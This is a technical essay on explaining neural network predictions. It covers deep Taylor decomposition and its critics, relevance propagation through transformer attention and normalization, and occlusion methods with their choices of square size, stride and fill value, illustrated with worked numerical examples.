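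Suppose the weights are 1, 2 and −1, the bias is −1 and the inputs are 3, 1 and 1. The neuron's activation is 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. The exciting inputs contribute 5 in total, so they have to shrink by three fifths to bring the activation to 0. This puts the root at (1.2, 0.4, 1). The first input falls by 1.8 and has a weight of 1, and the second falls by 0.6 and has a weight of 2, so their scores are 1.8 and 1.2. The third input doesn't change, so its score is 0.

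Other directions lead to other rules from the previous section. In the table, the LRP-0 denominator omits the bias, and the zᴮ-rule uses an input range of 0 to 4.

| Rule | Path from the input | Root point | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| z⁺-rule | shrink the exciting inputs | (1.2, 0.4, 1) | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0 |
| LRP-0 | straight towards zero | (0.75, 0.25, 0.25) | 2.25 | 1.5 | −0.75 |
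| w²-rule | shortest distance | (2.5, 0, 1.5) | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| zᴮ-rule | towards the least exciting input allowed | (1.875, 0.625, 2.125) | 1.125 | 0.75 | 1.125 |

All four root points switch the neuron off, and each set of scores adds up to 3. Yet the inhibiting input x₃ gets a negative score, zero or a positive score depending on the path.

Montavon and colleagues narrow the choice by requiring the root to be a possible input. After a ReLU layer, activations can't be negative. The w²-rule takes the shortest path to a root, which may lead to a negative activation, though it doesn't in this example, so the requirement rules it out for hidden layers. The path of the z⁺-rule always stays among possible activations, but so does the path of LRP-0, which only shrinks every input towards zero. A further requirement, that no score may be negative, excludes LRP-0. Montavon and colleagues acknowledge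 that this requirement amounts to assuming the model contains no contradictory evidence, so the derivation doesn't independently justify ignoring negative evidence in the z⁺-rule.

### From one neuron to a network

The derivation works only if a root exists, and a positive bias can prevent that. For example, the neuron ReLU(x₁ + 1) has no root if x₁ can't be negative, because its output is then at least 1. Montavon and colleagues kept all biases at or below zero in the networks they trained. In networks trained by others, they treated a positive bias as an extra input that can receive relevance.

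A hidden neuron's relevance also isn't simply its activation. If the layer above uses the z⁺-rule, the relevance of neuron k is its activation times another factor:

R_k = a_k · Σₗ ( w_kl⁺ Rₗ / Σₖ′ a_k′ w_k′l⁺ )

The sum also depends on the activations, including a_k itself. The theory treats the sum as a constant, on the grounds that it changes only weakly. With that approximation, the single-neuron derivation applies in every layer, so the z⁺-rule can be used down to the first layer, where the zᴮ-rule or w²-rule replaces it.

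Montavon and colleagues tried this on pairs of handwritten digits. They trained a network to output 100 if a digit from 0 to 3 appeared next to a distractor from 4 to 9, and 0 if no digit from 0 to 3 was present. Expanding the whole network around its nearest root lost a large part of the relevance. The deep Taylor maps conserved all of it and had no negative scores, and the maps from the zᴮ-rule covered the target digit well. The rules guarantee conservation and no negative scores, so measuring these properties only confirms that the algebra is correct.

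They also compared the theory's rules with other versions of LRP on two ImageNet networks, CaffeNet and GoogleNet. LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet but gave overly sparse maps on GoogleNet, while the deep Taylor maps looked much alike on both. The LRP maps were sharper, though, and put less relevance on irrelevant parts of the image, which the authors couldn't yet explain.

### The criticism by Sixt and Landgraf

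The weakest step in the theory is treating part of the relevance as a constant. A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions, and its derivatives are constant within each one. A first-order expansion is therefore exact if the root lies in the same region as the input. If the root lies in another region, the derivatives there may be quite different, and nothing limits the error.

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, prove that working layer by layer doesn't enlarge the region from which a root may come. They also point out that the propagation rules don't ensure that the roots stay inside it. Even a non-positive bias doesn't guarantee a usable root. For example, a neuron with a bias of −1 outputs zero at the origin, but its derivative there is also zero, so a Taylor expansion at the origin can't explain why the neuron was active elsewhere.

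To test the rules, Sixt and Landgraf built a random, untrained network with three layers of ten neurons each. They computed the roots explicitly for 1,000 random inputs and compared the derivatives at each root with those at the input. Equal derivatives are necessary but not sufficient for two points to share a region, so the test was lenient. Still, none of the four rules passed every time, and for one rule only 38.7% of the roots passed. Some roots even gave the same network output as the original input, although the thing being explained is supposed to be absent at a root. These results are enough to refute a general guarantee, but they don't show how far roots stray from the input's region in trained networks. Sixt and Landgraf expect the problem to be worse in deeper networks, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth.

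They found a deeper problem in how the root depends on the input. Suppose that the root stays fixed for small changes of the input. Then the whole layer-by-layer procedure reduces to

R(x) = R(x̃) + ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x̃)

where ⊙ means multiplying input by input. With a root at zero that has no relevance, this is gradient × input, whose noise the theory was meant to avoid.

If the root does move with the input, the way it moves affects every layer below. For example, a neuron with activation a = 2 and root ã(a) = 1 has relevance R(a) = a − ã(a) = 1. The next step of the decomposition uses the derivative of this relevance. The derivative is 1 if the root stays fixed when a changes, 0 if the root moves by the same amount as a, and 2 if it moves by that amount in the opposite direction. The root and the relevance for this image are the same in all three cases, but the amounts sent to the layer below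 differ. The theory doesn't limit how the root can move, so Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory can justify any explanation.

In practice, people use a handful of named rules rather than inventing a root for every image, and a rule can be useful even if its derivation fails. But the z⁺-rule's theoretical foundation isn't a good reason to trust a map, because it would support a contradictory map equally well. Sixt and Landgraf also quote a 2019 overview of LRP, by Montavon and other developers of the method, which advises asking users what kind of explanation they find most understandable. That is sensible advice for designing a display, but using it to choose roots lets the desired answer influence the derivation.

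Part of the dispute was empirical. An earlier paper by Sixt found that z⁺ maps can ignore a network's later layers, and the CLEVR-XAI evaluation suggested in reply that this might matter only in very deep networks. Sixt and Landgraf retrained the same type of question-answering network to an accuracy of 93.47% and found that the maps still looked the same for a right and a wrong answer.

Researchers continued to use the framework. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) derived new rules from it for transformers. Their co-author Wojciech Samek had also worked on the original theory. They assume a constant reference point for each operation, and they note that choosing the input itself as that point gives gradient × input. This approach is compatible with the criticism but doesn't answer it, because it uses Taylor expansion to find candidate rules for single operations, and tests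 then have to show whether those rules work.

### What attention does to conservation

The rules of 2015 assume that a neuron adds up its inputs using weights that stay fixed after training. A transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models and many image classifiers, also multiplies activations by each other. It divides a text into tokens (words or parts of words), or an image into patches, and represents each one by a list of numbers. In an attention layer, every token i has a value vector Vᵢ, and the output for token j is a weighted average of these values:

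Oⱼ = Σᵢ AⱼᵢVᵢ

The layer computes new attention weights A for every input. It multiplies a query vector from token j by a key vector from token i to get a score, and a softmax turns the scores into the weights.

Attention weights don't work well as an attribution map on their own, because they are the same whichever output one wants to explain and they leave out the rest of the network. Achtibat and colleagues cite research that locates much of a language model's factual knowledge in its feed-forward layers, outside attention.

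Early uses of LRP on transformers had narrower aims. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to measure how much each attention head (one of several attention calculations run in parallel) contributed to a prediction, but did not carry relevance down to the tokens. According to Achtibat and colleagues, the standard rules fail to conserve relevance when two activations are multiplied and can become unstable at the softmax.

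A product shows why conservation fails. For f = a·v, gradient × input gives each factor a score of a·v, so together they receive twice the output. AttnLRP gives each factor half. For a whole attention layer, it first divides relevance among the terms of the sum, as LRP-0 would, and then splits each term equally between its weight and its value:

R(Vᵢ) = R(Aⱼᵢ) = ½ · ( AⱼᵢVᵢ / Oⱼ ) · Rⱼ

(This is for a single component of the value vectors. With several components, the weight collects relevance from all of them, and a small stabilizing constant keeps the denominator away from zero.)

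Suppose a token attends to two others with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and their values are 4 and −4. The output is 3 − 1 = 2, and suppose its relevance is also 2. The values then get relevances of 1.5 and −0.5, and so do the weights, for a total of 2. Gradient × input would give 3 and −1 to the values and the same to the weights, for a total of 4.

An equal split also matches the Shapley values of a product's two factors if "absent" means zero for both. Zero is a natural choice for an absent value but less so for an absent attention weight, since a softmax never outputs exactly zero. If an absent weight instead meant equal attention to both tokens, a weight of 0.5, the first term's 3 units would divide into 2.5 for the value and 0.5 for the weight.

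### Softmax and normalization

The relevance of the attention weights still has to pass through the softmax to the scores. A softmax over two scores of zero outputs one half twice, so part of its output belongs to no input at all. A rule that divided everything in proportion to the inputs would have to divide by zero here. AttnLRP linearizes the softmax at the actual scores and lets a bias term absorb the rest. If xᵢ are the scores, sᵢ the resulting weights and Rᵢ′ the relevances of those weights, the rule is

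Rᵢ = xᵢ · ( Rᵢ′ − sᵢ · Σⱼ Rⱼ′ )

Scores of about 1.10 and 0 produce the weights 0.75 and 0.25 from the example. The weights' relevances, 1.5 and −0.5, add up to 1. The first score gets 1.10 · (1.5 − 0.75), or about 0.82, and the second gets zero because its value is zero. The remaining 0.18 goes to the bias. Each score is the product of a query and a key, which split the first score's 0.82 equally.

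Adding 1 to both scores doesn't change the attention weights, because a softmax depends only on differences between scores. But under this rule, it changes the relevances of the two scores from 0.82 and 0 to about 1.57 and −0.75. Their sum is the same, but the second score now counts as substantial evidence against the output.

Layer normalization subtracts the average of a token's activations from each of them, divides the results by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Doubling all the activations leaves the result unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For any function with this property, the gradient × input scores add up to zero, so all the relevance would disappear. AttnLRP handles the subtraction and the learned scale with the ordinary rules, because they are linear, and passes relevance through the division unchanged.

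### Treating attention as a constant

*XAI for Transformers* (2022) had already shown that existing methods can severely violate conservation in transformers. It proposed "detaching" parts of the calculation, which means treating them as constants during the backward pass. When the attention weights and the normalization's standard deviation are held constant, attention and normalization become weighted sums, so LRP-0 applies to them.

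For the division in layer normalization, detaching gives the same result as AttnLRP, since dividing by a constant leaves each activation's relevance with that activation. The two approaches differ at attention. In the numerical example, detaching assigns relevance of 3 and −1 to the values and none to the attention weights. This conserves the full 2, whereas AttnLRP loses 0.18 at the softmax. But no relevance reaches the queries and keys, so the map shows what a token collected from other tokens but not why it attended to them. A word that affected the prediction only by directing attention elsewhere would get a score of zero.

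Achtibat and colleagues tested their rules on the language models LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5 and on vision transformers, and reported that their maps were more faithful than those from detaching, gradient methods or perturbation. AttnLRP needs about as much computation as one backward pass. It also gives every hidden neuron a relevance, which helped them find neurons to intervene on. By switching off one neuron and activating others, they changed a language model's answer from "Arctic" to "Desert" or "Candy Store". This is evidence that the relevances can identify neurons with a causal role, though a few successful interventions don't show how often they do.

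Some of the advantage over detaching may have little to do with attention. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* notes that the early implementation of detaching used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and didn't redistribute relevance properly through the feed-forward layers, whose nonlinear functions also need a rule. The usual rule passes relevance through such a function unchanged, as with ReLU. A comparison with that implementation therefore tests the treatment of both kinds of layer at once.

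Splitting products equally also makes the result depend on how a program groups a calculation. Suppose x·y·z has a relevance of 1. If the program computes x·y first, z gets ½ and x and y get ¼ each. If it computes y·z first, x gets ½ instead, even though the function is the same. This affects transformers that omit the softmax to save computation, because their attention layers multiply queries, keys and values in such a chain. Batch normalization caused the same kind of problem in convolutional networks, but there, merging layers offered a standard form to start from.

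### Positions, new architectures and new uses

Attention alone ignores the order of tokens, because shuffling them doesn't change a weighted average of their values. Many transformers therefore add a position vector to each token's vector before the first layer. Suppose one component of the sum is 4, of which 3 comes from the token and 1 from its position, and its relevance is 2. LRP-0 assigns 1.5 to the token and 0.5 to the position. A map that shows only the tokens' share leaves out a quarter of this relevance, even though a patch of blue may well count as sky partly because it is at the top of the image.

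*Revisiting LRP* (2025) calls positional attribution "the missing ingredient" in explaining transformers and proposes rules that carry relevance through the position encodings. Many recent language models use rotary encodings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. These encodings don't add a separate position vector to the token embedding, so the rule can't just split a sum and has to extract the position's share of relevance from the rotation. Users may or may not want separate relevance scores for positions, depending on their question. For a heatmap of an image, someone still has to decide how to combine each patch's content and position scores.

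*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, a method meant to avoid the labour of writing new rules for every architecture. It works on the graph of elementary operations that software already records for computing gradients. It adds the information that LRP needs to each node, then moves backwards from the output, normally processing a node once all the relevance from above has arrived. If the relevance can't yet be divided, the method creates a "promise". The nodes below record how to repeat their forward calculation and how to distribute relevance, and the program completes these steps later. This could make LRP much easier to apply to an unfamiliar network, but it doesn't settle which rule an operation should have. The halving of products, for instance, is still debatable.

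Other researchers use relevance to study a model's behaviour over many predictions. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) looks at forecasting models and computes AttnLRP-style relevance as the input times a modified gradient, in one backward pass. It then averages the absolute relevance of each input variable over many examples:

G̃ⱼ = E[ |Rⱼ(X)| ]

The paper uses this average in place of the expected squared derivative of the forecast, which measures how sensitive the forecast is to each variable. It assumes that both measures rank the variables in the same order. But the rankings can differ, as they did for the two investments. A variable with small values can rank low by relevance even if the forecast is highly sensitive to it. Putting all variables on a common scale first would reduce the problem.

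Researchers have also adapted LRP to Mamba, an architecture that reads its input as a sequence and updates an internal state at each step. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compares attribution maps with recordings of where people looked on chest X-rays, photographs of birds, and faces showing emotions. The maps came from versions of LRP for a vision transformer and Vision Mamba, and from Grad-CAM and two related methods for convolutional networks. The transformer's maps concentrated on small, distinctive details, while those of the convolutional networks were more diffuse. Vision Mamba's maps matched human gaze well on medical images. On other images, they sometimes covered nearly the same area as the gaze maps but had almost no linear correlation with them, which means the strongest scores fell in different places.

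Stefani and colleagues read these results as differences between architectures, but they used a different attribution method for each one, so some of the differences may come from the methods. Grad-CAM's heatmaps would look diffuse on almost any network because their grid is coarse. Human gaze has the same weakness as a hand-drawn outline, since a network may rely on something people don't look at.

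## Occlusion: covering part of the image and measuring the change

The same occlusion program works for any classifier that takes an image and returns a score, because occlusion doesn't need the propagation rules that LRP requires for each kind of layer. The difficulty is choosing how much of the image to cover and what to put there, since both choices affect the map.

### The sliding square

Zeiler and Fergus introduced the procedure in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. The steps are:

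1. Run the network on the original image x and record the score f(x) for the chosen class.
2. Cover a square in the top left corner with grey.
3. Run the network on the covered image and subtract its score from f(x).
4. Uncover the square, move it a few pixels to the right and repeat step 3. At the end of a row, move down and start again from the left.
5. When the square has been everywhere, arrange the differences as a map.

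The distance that the square moves each time is the stride. If xₖ is the image with the square at position k, the result for that position is

dₖ = f(x) − f(xₖ)

A positive difference means covering the region lowered the score, so the region counted in favour of the class. A negative difference means the score rose.

Zeiler and Fergus drew one value for each position of the square. If the squares overlap, a program can instead give each pixel the average of the differences from all the squares that covered it. For example, if only the middle pixel in a row of five matters, and covering it lowers the output by 1, a "square" two pixels wide with a stride of one has four positions, with differences of 0, 1, 1 and 0. The five pixels' average scores are then 0, ½, 1, ½ and 0. The middle pixel's neighbours get half its score only because they are next to it. The scores add up to 2, but covering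 the whole row would lower the output by only 1, so occlusion doesn't guarantee conservation.

In *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space*, Valois, Niinuma and Fukui (2023) add up the effects of all the masks that covered a pixel, then rescale the whole map. On a regular grid, adding would favour the middle of the image, because more masks cover the pixels there. With a 32-pixel square and a stride of 8, for example, a pixel in the middle lies under 16 squares and a corner pixel under one.

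On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a 32-pixel square moved 8 pixels at a time has (224 − 32)/8 + 1 = 25 positions in each direction, which requires 625 forward passes, plus one for the original image. Covering every pixel separately takes 50,176 passes, and halving the stride roughly quadruples the number of passes. Ancona and colleagues mention running times of up to hours for a single image. Occlusion has one advantage over LRP when several classes are of interest, because every forward pass returns the scores of all the classes, so the same 625 passes provide a map for each of them.

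### What the first experiments showed

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether their network located the object in a photograph or relied on its surroundings. They slid a grey square over three test images and recorded the most probable class and the probability of the correct class at each position.

One photograph shows a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the ball was still visible, the network's top answer became "tennis ball". For most other positions of the square, the top answer remained "pomeranian". Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network was localizing the objects. Their three example images fit that conclusion but are too few to establish it for a network with 1,000 classes. The network could also still rely partly on the background, even when covering the object causes a large drop.

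They also recorded how the sliding square changed the total activation of one feature map in the last convolutional layer, the one that responded most strongly to the uncovered image. In a photograph of a car, this map responded to the lettering on the car, but the probability of the correct class fell most when the square covered a wheel. In another photograph, the strongest map responded to people's faces, while the class probability depended on a dog. A strong response inside the network therefore does not by itself show that a region matters for the class.

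Zeiler and Fergus also covered the same part of the face in images of five different dogs, recorded which features inside the network rose and which fell, and measured how much this pattern differed between dogs. In the fifth layer, the difference was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for random parts. Covering an eye therefore had a fairly consistent effect from dog to dog, although nobody had taught the network what an eye was. In the seventh layer, the gap between face parts and random parts almost disappeared, with values of 0.068 to 0.069 for the eyes and nose and 0.073 for random parts.

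### The size of the square

Ancona and colleagues made several maps of one photograph using grey squares of different sizes, and only the larger squares produced a map that focused on the main subject. In another trial, on the class "tiger cat" with squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide, 35 pixels gave a good compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. But judging the maps by their appearance doesn't show which one best reflects the network.

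In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen show the problem with two artificial images of a tennis ball on a black background. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, squares of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank maps, because covering so little of the ball barely changed the network's output. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the square until the area was much larger than the ball.

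The second effect is that a large square makes a small object look wider on the map. A 53-pixel square completely covers a 19-pixel ball at 35 positions in each direction, and at least partly covers it at 71. If the map records each result at the centre of the square, the ball appears as a block between 35 and 71 pixels wide. Nobody can reliably choose a square size in advance that avoids both errors, because the map is supposed to help show how large the relevant object is.

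Bansal and colleagues measured the effect on 1,735 ImageNet images with four classifiers. They kept the stride at 3 and compared the map from a 29-pixel square with those from squares of 5, 17, 41 and 53 pixels. On average, the occlusion maps varied more than the maps from two other methods did when their settings changed. This ranking partly reflects the range of settings, because going from 5 to 53 pixels is a big change. Two of the classifiers had been trained to resist small changes to pixels. Their gradient maps were much more stable than those of ordinary networks, but their occlusion maps were not.

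Changing the square's width by even one pixel had some effect. Maps from squares 52, 53 and 54 pixels wide were almost identical by SSIM, but when Bansal and colleagues used them to locate the object, the error varied by about 10% of its average for the two ordinary classifiers.

Bigger squares also change what occlusion measures, because they remove more features at once. This matters when features can substitute for each other or work only in combination.

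### Stride, and the choice of score

With a large stride, occlusion can miss an object because no single square covers all of it. Suppose a 32-pixel-wide object is centred on the border between two adjoining 32-pixel squares. With a stride of 32, each square covers only half of the object, and if the network can recognise it from the other half, the map will be nearly blank there. With a stride of 8, another square covers the whole object, so the map will show a change there.

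*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (Schlegel and Hänsch, 2026) found this kind of disruption in satellite images. Squares placed side by side often broke up object outlines, especially when the squares were large. Overlapping them helped somewhat.

The map also depends on whether the program records the logit or the probability. Zeiler and Fergus used the probability. Suppose the Pomeranian photograph has logits of 4 for "pomeranian" and 3 for "tennis ball", and ignore all other classes. The probability of "pomeranian" is 0.73. If covering the ball lowers the "tennis ball" logit to 0 and leaves the "pomeranian" logit unchanged, the probability of "pomeranian" rises to 0.98. The ball's score for "pomeranian" is therefore −0.25 on a probability map and zero on a logit map. The probability map is the right one for explaining why the network chose one class over the other.

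Probabilities are less useful when the network is nearly certain. With logits of 10 and 0, the first class has a probability of 0.99995. If a square lowers the first logit to 7, the probability is still 0.9991, so the three-unit drop barely shows on the map. This may have contributed to the blank tennis-ball maps, since Bansal and colleagues recorded probabilities and both images started at 0.985 or above.

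### The fill value, and the off-distribution objection

For a linear model, replacing a pixel value x by a fill value v changes the output by w·(x − v), where w is the pixel's weight. A pixel that already has the fill value gets a score of zero, however large its weight is. Black squares therefore can't show that a black object mattered, and grey squares have the same problem with grey ones. (The words can mislead here. If a program subtracts the average colour from every image before running the network, a fill of zero is that average colour and not black.)

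A more serious problem with deep networks is that the covered image may be unlike anything in the training data. A grey square over a dog's head removes the head but also adds a grey shape with four sharp edges. The difference dₖ includes both effects, so, as Valois and colleagues point out, it is unclear which one lowered the score.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how serious this can be. They divided each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out more and more of the patches. The main convolutional network they tested was a ResNet-50.

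Blacking out half the patches shifted the network's predictions from a fairly even spread over all 1,000 classes toward a few unrelated ones, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The network classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. These predictions make some sense as descriptions of the black squares, which look a little like a crossword.

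Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias, an error caused by how a missing region is represented. Two further results support their interpretation. The network's predictions changed quickly even when they first removed the least salient patches, which were mostly background. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the new predictions had little to do with the original one, according to a measure of how closely related the class names are. If the network had only lost some evidence, it should more often have predicted an animal similar to the flatworm.

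Filling the patches with the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel gave results close to those for black. Blurring the patches reduced the bias, but a blurred patch still contains information about what was there. Jain and colleagues could roughly make out the subject of many photographs even after blurring the whole image. A small score on a blur map may therefore mean only that the blur left enough of the region intact.

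These experiments covered much more of the image than a sliding square does. A quarter of the image is 49 patches, while one 32-pixel square covers about 2%. A single square probably causes less bias, and the bias also fell when the patches were very large. The results apply more directly to methods that hide many regions at once.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is one of these methods. It switches off random combinations of regions, records the logit each time, and fits a weighted sum that predicts the logit from which regions were present, using each region's weight as its score. Jain and colleagues ran it with 1,000 combinations per image and eight different fill colours. For the ResNet, the top-ranked regions from two colours agreed barely more than random selections did. Blacking out the top-ranked regions also changed the network's predictions about as quickly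 as blacking out random ones.

### Leaving patches out altogether

A convolutional network needs some value at every position in the image, but the attention layers of a vision transformer accept any number of tokens. Jain and colleagues could therefore delete the tokens of the covered patches and pass the others through the rest of the network, without choosing a fill value.

The comparison model was a small vision transformer similar in size to the ResNet-50. Both were trained on the same photographs with only basic random cropping and flipping. The transformer usually kept its original answer even with large parts of the image missing, and when its answer did change, the new one tended to be related (for example, "sea slug" instead of "flatworm"). Its LIME maps also passed the test that the ResNet's had failed. Removing the regions they ranked highest changed the transformer's answers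 faster than removing random regions or the regions ranked highest for the ResNet.

Removing tokens might disrupt a network trained on complete images as much as a black square does. To check, Jain and colleagues retrained both networks on images with half the patches missing. After retraining, the ResNet was much more stable when they removed patches, while the transformer behaved almost as before. This suggests that missing tokens hadn't disrupted the original transformer much. Retraining is a possible remedy for convolutional networks, but a map of the retrained network may not explain the original.

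Deleting tokens seems to account for only part of the difference. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches for the transformer instead, it was still much less biased than the ResNet, and deleting the tokens reduced the bias further. The architecture itself seems to make the network less sensitive to black patches. LIME maps made by deleting tokens naturally agree across fill colours, because there is no colour to change.

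Another experiment was closer to how people use occlusion. Jain and colleagues blacked out the people in 21,634 photographs from MS-COCO, a collection with labelled objects, and checked which other objects the networks still detected. The transformer's list of objects changed less than the ResNet's. Some of the ResNet's changes may have been artifacts of the black areas. But a person can also be real evidence for a nearby object, so a network that uses context should sometimes change its answer.

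Valois and colleagues tried to reduce the problem without deleting anything. Many networks train on altered copies of images, such as rotated or colour-shifted ones. Their method applies such changes to the image with and without a mask, collects the network's last internal features for each set of altered images, and measures how far the main directions of the two sets of features diverge. They report better results than common methods on ImageNet. But the masked images contain black regions, so the objection still applies. The method also compares features instead of class scores, so it gives one map for the image and can't explain "dog" and "cat" separately.

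### Filling the hole with something plausible

Another response is to cover the region with content that could have been there. Prediction difference analysis, which Zintgraf and colleagues introduced in 2017, slides a window over the image and replaces its contents with random samples. As Schlegel and Hänsch describe it, the samples come either from the same place in other images or from a normal distribution fitted to the surrounding pixels. Averaging over n samples gives

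dₖ = f(x) − (1/n) Σⱼ f(xₖⱼ)

where xₖⱼ is the image with sample j in window k. If the original score is 9, and two samples give scores of 8 and 6, the window's score is 9 − 7 = 2. The average makes the result less dependent on any one fill, but it multiplies the cost. Ten samples at each of 625 positions take 6,250 forward passes.

A patch from another photograph has ordinary colours and textures but may not match its surroundings. An image generator can fill the covered area with content that does. The resulting image looks natural, so the off-distribution objection is much weaker, but the map then depends on what the generator learned.

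Suppose the square covers a dog's face. With the rest of the dog still visible, one generator may fill the square with another dog's face. The score for "dog" then hardly changes, and the face gets an importance score near zero even if the network relied on it heavily. A generator trained mostly on landscapes may fill the square with grass, and the score for "dog" drops, even though the photograph and the classifier are the same. The map measures how the network's response to the actual face differs from its response to the generator's replacement.

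That can be reasonable to measure, as long as the reader knows what is being measured. It also complicates ranking fill values. Schlegel and Hänsch describe a reliability score by Bluecher and colleagues (2024), which is higher when the network remains confident in the original class after part of the image is covered. An unnatural fill tends to lower this confidence, so a low score can be a sign of one. But the generator that repaints the dog's face would score very well, even though its map would be the least informative about the face.

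### Random masks

RISE, a method that Petsiuk and colleagues published in 2018, doesn't slide a square at all. It multiplies the image by random masks with values between 0 and 1, which darken some areas and leave others visible. It then adds up the masks, weighting each one by the class score of the masked image:

R(p) ∝ Σₖ f(x ⊙ Mₖ) · Mₖ(p)

Here Mₖ(p) is the visibility of pixel p under mask k, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. A pixel scores highly if the class score tends to be high when that pixel is visible.

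Suppose only patch A affects the output, which is 0.9 when A is visible and 0.1 when it is black. If the masks hide each patch independently half the time, the average output is 0.9 when A is visible and 0.5 when some other patch is visible. The irrelevant patch therefore gets more than half of A's score. With a sliding square, a score of zero means that covering the patch has no effect, but here zero has no special meaning and only the differences between patches are informative. Subtracting the average output when a patch is hidden would fix this, giving 0.8 for A and 0 for the other patch.

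Random masks cover regions in many combinations, so they can reveal effects that a single square misses. They also hide large parts of the image at once, a condition under which Jain and colleagues found severe bias in convolutional networks. Schlegel and Hänsch report that Pihlgren and Främling (2025) varied several parts of the RISE procedure and found that how the image is divided into regions and how masks are sampled could affect the explanations more than the formula for computing scores.

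### Five fills on radar images of floods

Schlegel and Hänsch made their own systematic comparison on satellite radar images of floods. Water usually looks dark in these images, so a dark fill isn't neutral. They trained a U-Net, a convolutional network that classifies every pixel, to separate water from background. The images came from Sen1Floods11, a collection of about 450 hand-labelled 512-by-512-pixel images from eleven floods.

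The network classifies each pixel, so it has no single class score for the whole image. Schlegel and Hänsch instead averaged the change in the probability of water over the area where the network had predicted water, leaving out the covered region. A patch of water therefore gets a positive score if covering it makes the network less certain about the other water, and a negative score if covering it makes the network more certain.

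The covered regions were either squares 8, 32 or 128 pixels wide, placed side by side or overlapping by half, or irregular segments that followed the outlines in the image. Covering the whole image with side-by-side squares takes 16 forward passes at 128 pixels and 4,096 at 8 pixels. Smaller squares gave smaller scores because they remove less of the image. Large squares often covered both a river and its banks, so it was impossible to tell which had produced the score. Segments that followed the river largely avoided this problem.

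To compare fills, they kept the squares at 32 pixels and tried five replacements:

- the lowest value in the image
- the average value of the background
- a random constant based on the surrounding pixels
- a patch from another image
- the covered pixels themselves, in random order

The maps could contradict each other completely. The table shows typical scores for a group of images with a lot of water, mostly wide rivers.

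| Fill | Score of the water | Score of the background |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest value | mostly positive | mostly positive, generally higher |
| Average background | positive | negative |
| Shuffled pixels | negative | positive |

The lowest value resembles very dark water, so putting it on land creates a false sign of water that disrupts the network's prediction and makes the land look important for recognising the flood. The average background removes any water it covers and smooths the land elsewhere. Shuffling keeps the brightness values but destroys their arrangement, so its maps mostly highlighted shorelines and narrow rivers.

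After Schlegel and Hänsch averaged over repeated samples, the two fills that draw on other pixels or images gave maps similar to those for the average background. Most of the dataset is land, so most random samples are land too. A fill drawn from the data represents absence with whatever is common in the dataset, which would be water if the images showed mostly open water.

Schlegel and Hänsch divided the images into five groups, and the scores for water also changed sign between groups under the same fill. This finding needs some caution, because they formed the groups using the scores as well as features such as the amount of water. The contradiction between fills doesn't have this problem, because it concerns the same images.

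They then tested which maps were more faithful by deleting regions in order of their scores and tracking how well the network still detected the water. They measured this on 44 test images with the Dice score, which measures overlap with the hand-drawn labels and is 1 for a perfect match. For the lowest-value maps, the Dice score typically averaged above 0.7 over the whole deletion. It stayed near 0.8 for much of the process and dropped only when the deletion reached the water, so the regions these maps ranked highest can't have mattered much.

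For the average background and the two sampled fills, the result depended on the image. Where the maps ranked land first, the average Dice score was about 0.6 to 0.7. Where they ranked water first, the score fell to about 0.3 after deleting 30% of the regions in one group and only 10% in another. Shuffling gave averages near 0.7 in two groups and near 0.3 in the other three. Schlegel and Hänsch suspect that the low averages are a coincidence, even though they look like good evidence for the shuffled maps. In those three groups, the water consists of narrow rivers and small fragments. A map that responds to broken shorelines will highlight them whether or not it shows what the network uses.

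The deletion test also needed a fill value. Schlegel and Hänsch first tried random noise, but the network classified the noisy regions as water regardless of what had been there before. They then replaced water with the average background and background with the average water. For water, this is the same replacement that produced one of the five sets of maps, so the test isn't independent of the methods it compares.

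## When relevance propagation and occlusion must agree and when they cannot

In many networks, the score from the simplest version of each method equals a pixel's value times a slope, so LRP and occlusion can give the same scores even though LRP works through the network's weights and occlusion looks only at its outputs. Ancona and colleagues showed this by rewriting several attribution methods as the input multiplied by some form of derivative. For occlusion, they used a version that sets one feature at a time to zero.

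### The slope at the image and the average slope

LRP-0 follows almost the same steps as the chain rule. Suppose the relevance of a neuron j is its activation times the derivative of the output f with respect to that activation, Rⱼ = aⱼ · ∂f/∂aⱼ. This is true of the output neuron, whose relevance is f and whose derivative is 1. The message that neuron j sends to its input i is then

(aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · aⱼ · ∂f/∂aⱼ = aᵢ · wᵢⱼ · (aⱼ/zⱼ) · ∂f/∂aⱼ

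The chain rule has the same form, except that it uses the slope of the nonlinear function where LRP-0 uses the ratio aⱼ/zⱼ, the neuron's output divided by its total input. An active ReLU passes its input on unchanged, so the slope and the ratio are both 1, and for an inactive ReLU both are 0. Adding up the messages gives Rᵢ = aᵢ · ∂f/∂aᵢ for the layer below, and the same argument applies to each layer down to the pixels. In a ReLU network, LRP-0 is therefore the same as gradient × input, and LRP-ε approaches it as ε shrinks to zero.

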